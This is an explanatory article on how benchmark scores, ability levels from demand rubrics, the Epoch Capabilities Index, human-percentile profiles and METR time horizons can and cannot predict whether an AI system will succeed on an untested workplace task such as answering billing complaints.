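# Judging from capability scores whether an AI system can do a new task

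## What does a measured ability level say about an AI system?

Developers and outside testers measure AI systems mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, on a subject such as school mathematics, chemistry or law, and the result is usually the percentage of questions the system answered correctly. Some research groups also use the system's answers to estimate its abilities. An ability here is an inferred property, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, that helps explain why a system succeeds on many different tests. Both the percentages and the ability estimates are called capability scores, and both come from material prepared for testing, which generally differs from the material people want to use the system on.

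Suppose that a water company wants a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer customers' complaints about their bills. The company can look up the model's scores on dozens of benchmarks, but no one has tested the model on the complaints. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, call this a scoping problem, in which an organisation has to decide which tasks to give to AI, which to leave with people and which to split between them. There are far too many tasks to test the system on all of them with the time and money available, and real work eventually brings combinations of difficulties that no test contained. So the company has to infer how the model will do on new work from what it already knows about the model.

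### Performance and ability

A task is a kind of work together with a standard for judging the result, and an instance is one concrete case of it. For example, answering billing complaints is a task, and answering one customer's letter about a double charge is an instance. Testers observe success or failure only on instances. Performance is the share of instances in a given set on which the system succeeds.

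The percentage of questions an AI system answers correctly depends heavily on which set of questions it is given. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports how one mid-sized model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored on four sets, all commonly treated as tests of reasoning. The model got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; 61.8% on the easier half of an olympiad mathematics benchmark; 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; and 13.3% on the harder half of the olympiad benchmark. A typical GSM8K problem requires little quantitative or logical reasoning, while a typical hard olympiad problem requires a great deal. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier olympiad half, but it also requires scientific knowledge, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

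A performance score describes a system on a particular set of questions, so a different set gives a new score. Even within one set, the score is a poor guide to single problems. DeepSeek's larger R1 model scored 79.8% on problems from a well-known American mathematics competition, but a reader cannot tell from that score whether the model solves a particular one of them.

Prunty and colleagues compare an AI system to a high jumper. We learn very little about an athlete from knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts, since the bar may have been at one metre or at two. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at any height. The two metres are a property of the jumper, measured on the same scale as the bar. An ability level is likewise meant to be a system's position on a scale on which instances also have positions.

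### Reading the level off a curve

Zhou and colleagues constructed 18 scales for rating what a task instance demands of an AI system. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern other sources of difficulty, such as the amount of work in a question. Each scale runs from 0, where an instance doesn't require the ability, to a top category of "5 or above". *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from the scale for spatial and physical reasoning. Copying text between documents is at level 0, and working out where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is at level 3. An instance's position on a scale is called its demand level. A language model assigns this level by following written descriptions of the levels.

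Once the demand levels are set, the testers measure one ability of one system at a time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of natural-science knowledge in Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. They ran the model on 16,108 instances from 20 benchmarks and marked each answer right or wrong. They then kept only the 3,785 instances on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural-science knowledge, so that a failure would more likely reflect a gap in that knowledge than, say, difficulty with algebra. They plotted the model's success rate at each demand level and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from high success at low demand to failure at high demand. This plot is the model's characteristic curve. The ability level is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 in this case.

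The 50% mark is a convention from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. Llama's ability level of 4.3 means that it has even odds of answering a question correctly at that level, better odds at 3, much better at 2 and worse at 5. Even odds would be far too poor for most paid work, so a user will usually want to give it tasks well below that level. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, describes AI systems as able to reason up to a point, which the method locates for each model. That description is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean that a model answers everything correctly below that point and nothing above it. The chance of success falls gradually as questions get harder.

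### The formula

The logistic curve has a short formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − demand)))

P is the probability that the system succeeds on an instance. "Ability" is the system's ability level and "demand" is the instance's demand level, both on the same scale, and the margin is ability minus demand. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The slope, a, determines how sharply the curve falls around the ability level. When ability equals demand, the margin is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so P is one half whatever the slope, in line with the 50% convention. P approaches 1 as the margin increases and 0 as it decreases. With a slope of 1, each additional level of ability multiplies the odds of success, P divided by 1 − P, by e.

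The formula comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that places a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, fixes the slope at 1, and a two-parameter version estimates the slope from the data. Psychometricians commonly draw the curve for one question and many people. Zhou and colleagues' method instead draws it for one system and many questions, as the supplement to their paper explains, and uses no other system's results in the estimate.

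With the formula one can see how a single ability level gives rise to different performance figures. Take Llama's level of 4.3 and a slope of 1, which is a round number for illustration and not the fitted value. The 3,785 instances then come out like this:

| Demand level | Instances | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 91% |
| 3 | 663 | 79% |
| 4 | 2,366 | 57% |
| 5 | 699 | 33% |

Weighting each chance by the number of instances gives an expected accuracy of 57%, which is fairly close to the actual 62% even though the slope was made up. Zhou and colleagues imagine repeating the level-5 questions 500 times in the data. Nearly all of the average would then come from level 5, and accuracy would drop below 40%. The success rate at each level would not change, however, and the fitting procedure gives the same weight to every level with at least 100 instances. The curve and the ability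 level of 4.3 would therefore stay the same.

This is a somewhat easy case because copies of a question necessarily have the same success rate as the original, while new level-5 questions might not. For example, two questions that both demand level 5 in natural-science knowledge can meet the selection rule even if only one also demands level 5 in logical reasoning. According to the supplement, the curves depend on which demands happen to occur together in the collection of questions, and the fit may be poor where questions mix many demands. An ability level therefore varies much less than a percentage with the choice of questions, but it still depends somewhat on that choice.

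### What one number leaves out

The ability level is one of two numbers that define the curve, and the other is the slope. If two systems both have level 4, but one has a slope of 3 and the other a slope of 0.5, the first succeeds on 95% of level 3 instances and the second on 62%. Measured slopes differ a good deal. Across the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the curves for attention (finding specific elements in a stream of information) were steep, so an instance's demand level separated success from failure quite well. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences were much flatter, and demand level separated success from failure less well there than for any other ability. AI systems differ in this respect from the idealised high jumper, who clears everything up to two metres and nothing above, which amounts to an infinite slope.

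Near the ends of the scale, the level also depends partly on assumptions. Zhou and colleagues compute it as the area under the characteristic curve from demand 0 upwards. With the formula above, that area is ln(1 + exp(a × c)) / a, where ln is the natural logarithm and c is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. For a crossing point of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the area is 4.31, so the two measures are practically the same. For a weak system whose curve has the same slope but crosses at 0.5, the area is 0.97, almost double the crossing point. The area is preferable because it can never be negative, which suits a scale with a true zero.

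High ability levels are hard to measure because the collection has few questions at level 5 and no separate category beyond it. Several of the stronger models still came out with ability levels above 5, but a level of 6 or 7 is an extrapolation. The fit also includes an assumed success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team, the group behind the method, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it released the first version in March 2025. A current system would get most of these questions right, so the extrapolation would presumably have to reach even further.

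### The missing demand

Suppose the water company does have a sound ability level for its model, 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, and the slope as well. To calculate the chance of success with the formula, it also needs the complaint's demand level, which testing the model does not supply. The company can read the success rate at level 2 or level 4 from the characteristic curve, but the curve does not show whether a disputed bill is a 2 or a 4. Zhou and colleagues therefore set out two separate procedures, one for finding a system's ability levels and one for finding a task's demand levels. Prunty and colleagues likewise say that a profile of a system's abilities answers only half of the question of whether it suits a role.

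The company lacks three things: the demands of its own task, a rule for combining several abilities into one prediction, and grounds for trusting that prediction outside the test. Complaints vary from a misread meter to a three-year dispute about a leak that includes a solicitor's letter. The company therefore needs the spread of demand levels across the complaints it receives, for every ability they call for, rather than a single number.

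A combining rule is necessary because the formula takes only one ability, while a complaint calls for several: reading the letter, checking the arithmetic and working out what the customer wants. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the preprint of the 2026 paper, give the example of a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing an instance with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the system falls two levels short on the second ability. That seems sensible, but it assumes that the three spare levels on the third ability don't help. Averaging the margins on the two abilities the instance demands, −2 and +3, would give +0.5. With a slope of 1, the chance of success would then be 62%, compared with 12% using the lower margin alone.

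The ability levels come from questions that resemble exam questions. Zhou and colleagues chose instances with an objectively right answer that an automatic grader could check, and they left out tasks that require long passages of text or allow several valid answers. Replying to an angry customer, for example, can be done well in many ways. The ADeLe Team objects that ordinary benchmark averages depend on a match between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use. An ability level depends less on such a match, because the estimate holds even if the mix of easy and hard instances changes. But it still depends on a level-3 complaint being about as hard for the model as a level-3 exam question, and the only way to find out is to compare predictions with results on work that was not part of the test.

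## Which capability scores can be compared with a new task at all?

The water company has to place its complaints on a scale before any AI system has tried them. Once it has run the model on a few hundred complaints, it can count the successes and hardly needs a prediction. Several of the best-known capability scores have no rule for placing an untested task on their scale. The main exception comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon measures a task's difficulty solely by how long the task takes people.

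### Overall indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number per AI model. The research group Epoch AI calculates it with the same logistic formula as before, but uses the model's overall capability instead of the ability level and the difficulty of a whole benchmark instead of the demand level. The formula then gives the model's expected score on that benchmark. Slopes differ between benchmarks. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

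Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of their questions before estimating a system's ability. Epoch has no such ratings, so it has to estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original procedure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they apply it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts all the numbers together to roughly minimize the squared errors between predicted and real scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

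The scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI sets two reference points by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends using them to compare models.

Suppose the water company turns 200 complaints into a benchmark. To estimate its difficulty, the company needs results from at least two systems, because the slope is also unknown. Say that a model with a capability score of 140 handles 40% of the complaints well and a model at 150 handles 70%. The logarithm of the odds rises from −0.41 to 0.85 over ten points, which gives a slope of 0.125 and a difficulty of about 143. A third model at 160 should then handle 89%. The company can predict this without running the third model, but only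 because it has results from the other two. The difficulty also describes the 200 complaints as a set, so the company still can't tell how hard a particular complaint is, such as the three-year leak dispute.

Estimates of a benchmark's difficulty are especially unreliable when the model's score is near zero. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 2% would put the benchmark 39 points above the model, and a score of 1% would put it 46 points above. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point moves the estimate by less than half a point. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models did well on them.

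Because of the joint fit, a model's ECI can also change when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, even if the model's own results haven't changed. For example, a model at 160 is ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance between the two reference models. If new benchmarks widen that distance by a quarter but don't change the model's lead over GPT-5, its ECI drops to 158.

Epoch describes such shifts as slight. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A later table from Epoch AI lists them at 162.5 and 161.7. New results for the two models or changes in Epoch's method may explain part of the difference, which is small compared with Fable 5's 90% interval of roughly 159 to 166. Still, a buyer whose contract required a score of at least 161 would have rejected GPT-5.5 Pro in June and accepted it later.

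The ADeLe Team objects to this instability and to using a single number. Ho and colleagues concede the second point. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these indices keep the benchmark difficulties from the general fit and re-estimate only the model's capability. They show where a model is unusually strong, but they still can't place a new task on the scale until systems have tried it.

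Few measures track progress better than the ECI. Weak models all score zero on research-level mathematics, and strong ones all get nearly full marks on older tests, so no single benchmark covers the whole range. The ECI covers it at little cost and without assuming how fast AI improves. Epoch found that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the ECI also accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees.

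### Factors in tables of scores

An overall index assumes that one underlying capability is enough to explain the scores. Researchers can check this with factor analysis. They take a table of scores with a row for each system and a column for each test, look at which columns rise and fall together, and work out how many underlying quantities, called factors, would account for the pattern.

Researchers have found different numbers of factors in language models' scores. The ADeLe Team recounts that Ryan Burnell, Han Hao and two colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilic found a single general factor the same year. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two components using principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Ho and colleagues note that the first corresponds roughly to the ECI and the second to "Claudiness",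 a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models. The second component fits the prediction errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because both analyses used essentially the same data.

Each of the three results may correctly describe its own table, but they can't all be the number of abilities that language models have. Factor analysis detects only the abilities on which the systems in the table differ. Suppose a physics test and a history test each require reading and knowledge of the subject, and each score is the sum of the two. If reading and the two kinds of knowledge vary independently, the covariance between the tests equals the variance in reading. With a variance of 9 for reading and 3 for each kind of knowledge, the tests correlate at 9/12, or 0.75, and reading shows up as a common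 factor. If all the models later read equally well, the variance in reading is 0, so the correlation is 0 and the factor disappears, even though no model could pass either test without reading. For the same reason, factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks.

If a table of scores mixes tiny models with huge ones, one general factor could dominate it. The huge models do better on nearly everything, so the scores in all the columns rise together.

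Psychologists who study human intelligence can extract factors more easily, because the structure of human abilities is stable and they have spent decades assembling varied tests. AI researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are available. Burnham's benchmarks were largely about reasoning and mathematics, according to the ADeLe Team, and one can't extract a factor for social understanding from tests that don't require it.

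The ADeLe Team finds it inconsistent to accept that language models have only one to three abilities while also calling their abilities "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at similar ones. The inconsistency is milder if one reads factors as the main ways a particular batch of models differ. On that reading, a factor count is no evidence of how many separate abilities a task might require.

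The water company would also have trouble using the factors. Each test in the analysis has loadings, which measure how strongly its scores move with each factor. Calculating loadings for a new test requires many systems' scores on it. The company could guess that its complaints resemble some reading benchmark and use that benchmark's loadings, but factor analysis wouldn't help it make that guess. The method is better suited to finding redundant benchmarks. If scores on ten benchmarks always rise and fall together, running two of them may be enough.

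### Standing relative to people

Some researchers compare AI systems with people, who change much more slowly than the list of available models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's version of this comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of thinking.) The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several others. Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The result would be a profile of percentiles, which give the share of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

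Suppose the company's model scores at the 70th percentile in social cognition. Most adults can probably answer a polite letter about a double charge, so the 20th percentile might be enough for that task. Few could settle the leak dispute well, so even the 95th percentile might be too low. These thresholds are guesses, because the protocol ranks systems against people and has no step for ranking tasks.

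One could add such a step by giving the complaint to a sample of adults. If 30% of them dealt with it properly, the complaint would be at roughly the 70th percentile of difficulty. But the adults might fail for different reasons, some on the arithmetic and others on tact, so the company wouldn't know which faculty the 70 applied to. Burnell and colleagues also point out that some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI, and these tasks would be far too low on the scale.

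The framework's predictions are broad. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle in some real-world contexts, and a system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. That is plausible, but the company needs to know about one context. Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the actual workflows before deployment, and see their profiles as a way to explain failures and guide improvements. The profiles seem well suited to that. They are also easier to interpret than an ECI of 155, because readers have some idea of what it means to outperform 70% of adults.

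Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a related score in 2025 in their definition of AGI. The ADeLe Team describes it as a percentage calculated from the categories of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll framework, the dominant account of human cognitive abilities. A single percentage is easy to follow from year to year, but it hides how a system scored in each category. Two systems at 60% may be weak in different categories, and one of them may be useless for complaints.

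### Time as the measure of difficulty

METR measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The company can do the same without running any model, by asking an experienced clerk how long it would take to handle a complaint.

To find a model's position on the scale, METR first has experts complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then runs the model on the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes against the logarithm of the human time, so that going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as the same step as going from 5 hours to 10. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If t is the human time for a task, H the horizon and a the slope, the chance of success is

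P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^a)

This is the earlier formula with log H as the ability level and log t as the demand level. H refers to human working time, and AI systems are usually much faster when they succeed (METR, 2026). People often misread H as how long a model can work on its own.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, and two points are enough to calculate the slope, a. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (reported by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). For P to be 0.8 at 25 minutes, (25/137)^a must equal 0.25, so a is about 0.81. If a billing dispute takes a clerk 45 minutes, GPT-5's chance of success comes out at 71%.

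Models have improved a great deal since then. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The last column below is based on a 40-hour week and the assumption that the slope is the same as GPT-5's.

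| Human time for the task | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 99% |
| 45 minutes | 71% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 79% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 50% |

There are good reasons to use duration. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time an expert took on a task strongly predicted whether a model succeeded. METR attributes this to AI agents often struggling more to string many actions together than to carry out any single step. The ADeLe Team considers duration a simplistic measure, but it also found that its own scale for how long a task would take was very predictive. Time horizons are also easy for almost anyone to understand.

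The placing rule can also be used with an overall index if the index is converted to time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability numbers to the logarithm of METR's horizons. It accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Their formula, H = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), gives about 180 minutes for GPT-5, close to the 137 that METR measured. But the conversion seems to generalize poorly to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

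The horizons are imprecise, particularly for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January took eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

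ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR's original analysis had treated as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5 and the 45-minute dispute, the 71% could then be anywhere from 56% to 83%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. As with the ECI, the trend is more reliable than a prediction about one task.

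The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. The GPT-5 curve above gives a 94% chance of success on a 5-minute task and 80% on a 25-minute one, but on Fithian's account the two should be about equally hard. Many ordinary complaints would presumably fall in this range, where a clerk's estimate of the time needed is little help in predicting whether the model will succeed.

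A more basic problem is that a task's duration doesn't show what kind of work it involves. A clerk might spend an hour copying meter readings into a spreadsheet, or an hour deciding whether to cancel a bereaved customer's debt. METR's scale puts both tasks in the same place, but Zhou and colleagues' written rubrics would rate them differently on several abilities. When METR applied its method to computer tasks that depend on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. If that gap still held, and if the clerk's 45-minute dispute meant clicking through an old billing program, the 96% in the table would fall to between 37% and 56%.

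METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Designing a good evaluation may take a researcher longer than a week, which would make that failure unsurprising. But the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, which surely takes less than a week.

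## How can a new task's demands be rated before any system tries it?

METR can place a complaint on its scale using a clerk's estimate of how long it will take to answer, but that estimate doesn't show what kind of work is involved. A fuller rating has to start from the complaint's features, such as how hard the letter is to follow and what arithmetic the answer requires. Educational testers have for decades predicted the difficulty of exam questions from their features, partly because trying out every new question on pupils is slow.

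### Two precedents from education

In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model. As in the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty. But Fischer calculated the difficulty from the steps that a question requires:

difficulty = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ + c

Each q is the number of times the question requires a particular step, each w is the difficulty that step adds, and c is a constant that sets the zero of the scale. Fischer applied the model to school calculus, where the steps are rules of differentiation. If the power rule adds 0.3, the rule for sines 0.5 and the product rule 1.2, and c is 0, then differentiating x² sin x, which takes all three rules, has a difficulty of 2.0. A pupil with an ability of 2.0 has a 50% chance of getting it right. A tester can calculate the difficulty of a question that no pupil has seen,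 as long as pupils have answered other questions with the same steps.

Zhou and colleagues note two limits of the model in their paper's supplement. It gives each person only one ability, so it can't produce a profile of abilities. Its weights also come from a whole population of people and questions, and may change if the population does. So weights from last year's AI systems might be wrong for this year's.

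Lexile measures, which many American schools use to match pupils with books, put readers and texts on one scale. A computer program calculates a text's measure from the length of its sentences and how common its words are, and a reading test gives the pupil's measure. When the two are equal, the pupil should understand about 75% of the text, and when the text is 250 points higher, about 50%. The program can rate a text before any reader tries it, and the water company wants to rate its complaints before any system tries to answer them. But a complaint written in short sentences and common words can still be hard to answer, because the customer asks for something other than what they want.

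### The rubrics

Zhou and colleagues use written descriptions instead of counting steps as Fischer did. To choose which abilities to describe, they started from a list of 14 that earlier researchers had used to compare AI with human work, kept the seven that apply to language models, and split some of them to get 11. They then added five fields of knowledge and the two scales for other sources of difficulty. They count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two usually occur together. Factor analysis, by contrast, can't detect an ability on which all current systems are equal.

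The next step was to write a rubric for each scale, with a general description of the ability followed by a description of each level and three example tasks for it. On the scale for mind modelling and social cognition, a level 3 task "involves attributing cognitive or affective states" to someone. One example is recognising that a person who keeps checking their watch in a meeting probably wants to leave. Level 4 requires "a full theory of mind", meaning explicit reasoning about what another person believes or feels. At level 5 and above, several people's beliefs and intentions interact, as in a negotiation where each party is wrong about what the others would accept.

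The examples do much of the work, since words like "moderate" and "complex" mean little on their own. These come from the rubric for quantitative reasoning:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Naming the capital of Japan |
| 1 | Deciding whether 7 apples are more than 5 |
| 2 | Taking 20% off the price of a $50 shirt |
| 3 | Finding how long bacteria that double every 30 minutes take to grow from 100 to 10,000 |
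| 4 | Using calculus to find the volume of a rotated shape |
| 5+ | Building a model of future stock prices that allows for politics and investors' moods |

The water company can use this table to rate how much quantitative reasoning a disputed bill requires. The rating is nearly always 2, or perhaps 3 if the bill involves compound interest, because level 4 is university mathematics. Considering only the arithmetic, a model with an ability level of 4.5 and a slope of 1 would have a 92% chance of success at level 2.

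Under several rubrics, raters must not count the same difficulty twice. For example, technical vocabulary counts towards knowledge, not verbal comprehension. Raters of spatial reasoning must consider the easiest way to solve a task. One can solve a puzzle about cutting up a polygon with 2,019 sides without picturing the polygon, so it gets only 1 for spatial reasoning but 5+ for logical reasoning.

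Finally, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to apply the rubrics. They gave it one instance and one rubric at a time and told it to reason before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. Rating 16,108 instances on 18 scales produced 289,944 ratings. People doing the same task typically took 30 to 60 minutes for 50 ratings, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce them all.

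Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 instances from the 20 benchmarks and kept 16,108. They removed questions that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the benchmark, and questions on which two automatic graders disagreed. This was sensible for a test, but customers' letters are often ambiguous, and a rater might do worse on them than on the questions that were kept.

The ratings showed that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its demands. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as a good test of an ability if its average demand for that ability was at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1, and its average demand for everything unrelated was below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, which its designers present as a test of medical calculation, had the required spread only in attention, meaning how hard it was to find the right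 figures in the text. The condition on spread is debatable, since a benchmark made up entirely of level 4 logic puzzles would fail it. Still, a benchmark with "customer service" in its title may not make the same demands as the company's complaints.

### Long, familiar and guessable questions

Some questions are hard or easy for reasons that have little to do with ability. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise of ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. If a system gets each sum right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it passes the exercise only about 60% of the time. A tester who attributed the lower figure to weak quantitative reasoning would underestimate the system, because ten easy sums take more work than one but don't require more advanced reasoning.

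Zhou and colleagues therefore rate volume separately, as one of 18 scales. Volume is the time a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task, which is also how METR measures difficulty. Each level covers ten times as much time as the one before. Level 2 runs from 1 to 10 minutes, level 3 from 10 to 100 minutes, and level 4 from 100 to 1,000 minutes (about 16 hours).

Atypicality is a rating of how unlikely a system is to have seen the question before. "What is 2 + 2?" is at level 0, and adding two numbers of 16 and 17 digits is at level 3. When a question is common on the internet, a system may have memorised the answer, so its success is weak evidence of ability. The water company's complaints would mostly be at level 3, since billing disputes are common but the letters are private.

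The third quantity, unguessability, corrects for questions that a system can get right by luck. It is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing or following obvious cues, according to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A question with four equally tempting options scores 75, and a good open question scores 100. Zhou and colleagues calculate unguessability from the number of options. They don't count it among the 18 scales because it describes the question's format, for which a system can't have an ability level.

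### How well do raters agree?

A rubric is of little use if two people who follow it come to different levels. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 instances for each of the 18 scales and divided the resulting 900 instances among five people, so that three people rated each one. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

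Ratings picked at random from six levels have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. The agreement index is 1 if everyone chooses the same level and 0 if the ratings vary as much as random ones. By the usual formula, three people who choose 2, 2 and 3 get 0.89, and three who choose 2, 3 and 4 get 0.66. Researchers generally regard values above 0.7 as good.

Agreement among the human raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales and averaged 0.83. The raters then discussed every instance where their ratings differed by two or more levels, and took the majority's choice on the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86.

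The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o rates better than people. It was easier for GPT-4o because the meeting had already removed many human slips, which the raters blamed on tiredness, misread words and questions outside their expertise. All five raters had also helped write the paper, so a billing clerk reading the rubrics for the first time would probably agree with them less.

The index is also lenient, since two raters who were exactly one level apart on every instance would still get 0.83. An average of 0.86 therefore rules out extreme disagreement, but GPT-4o could have reached it while often being one level off. With a slope of 1, a one-level error can change the predicted chance of success from 50% to 73%. If the errors go in both directions, they partly cancel out across 200 complaints, so the company can trust the average demand of the set more than the level of any one complaint.

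Prunty and colleagues ran a different check, with two models as raters. They wrote rubrics for their own set of 18 abilities, which cover memory, executive control, the understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on all 18. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 if both models put the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

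The two models' ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.09 or less) for two of the abilities: attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. Prunty and colleagues dropped both. For the other 16, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and the models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions for each ability. The 74% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most of the questions were at levels 1 and 2, which left little room for the ratings to differ.

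The attention rubric's failure is odd, because attention had some of the steepest and most informative curves in Zhou and colleagues' results. But the rubric that failed differs from theirs and also covers suppressing distracting impulses, which is probably hard to detect in a written question.

Some of the disagreement between the two models was systematic. GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini for semantic memory (general knowledge). Prunty and colleagues averaged the two models' ratings. A steady bias does little harm if the same model rates both the test questions and the new task. If GPT-4o rates everything half a level too high, the ability levels will also be half a level too high, and the margin stays the same. The bias no longer cancels out if the company uses published ability levels but has a clerk rate the complaints. Switching to a newer rater halfway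 through is risky for the same reason, even if it is better. The choice of rater also matters, since Zhou and colleagues found that average agreement with the human consensus was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 but 0.74 for a small Llama model.

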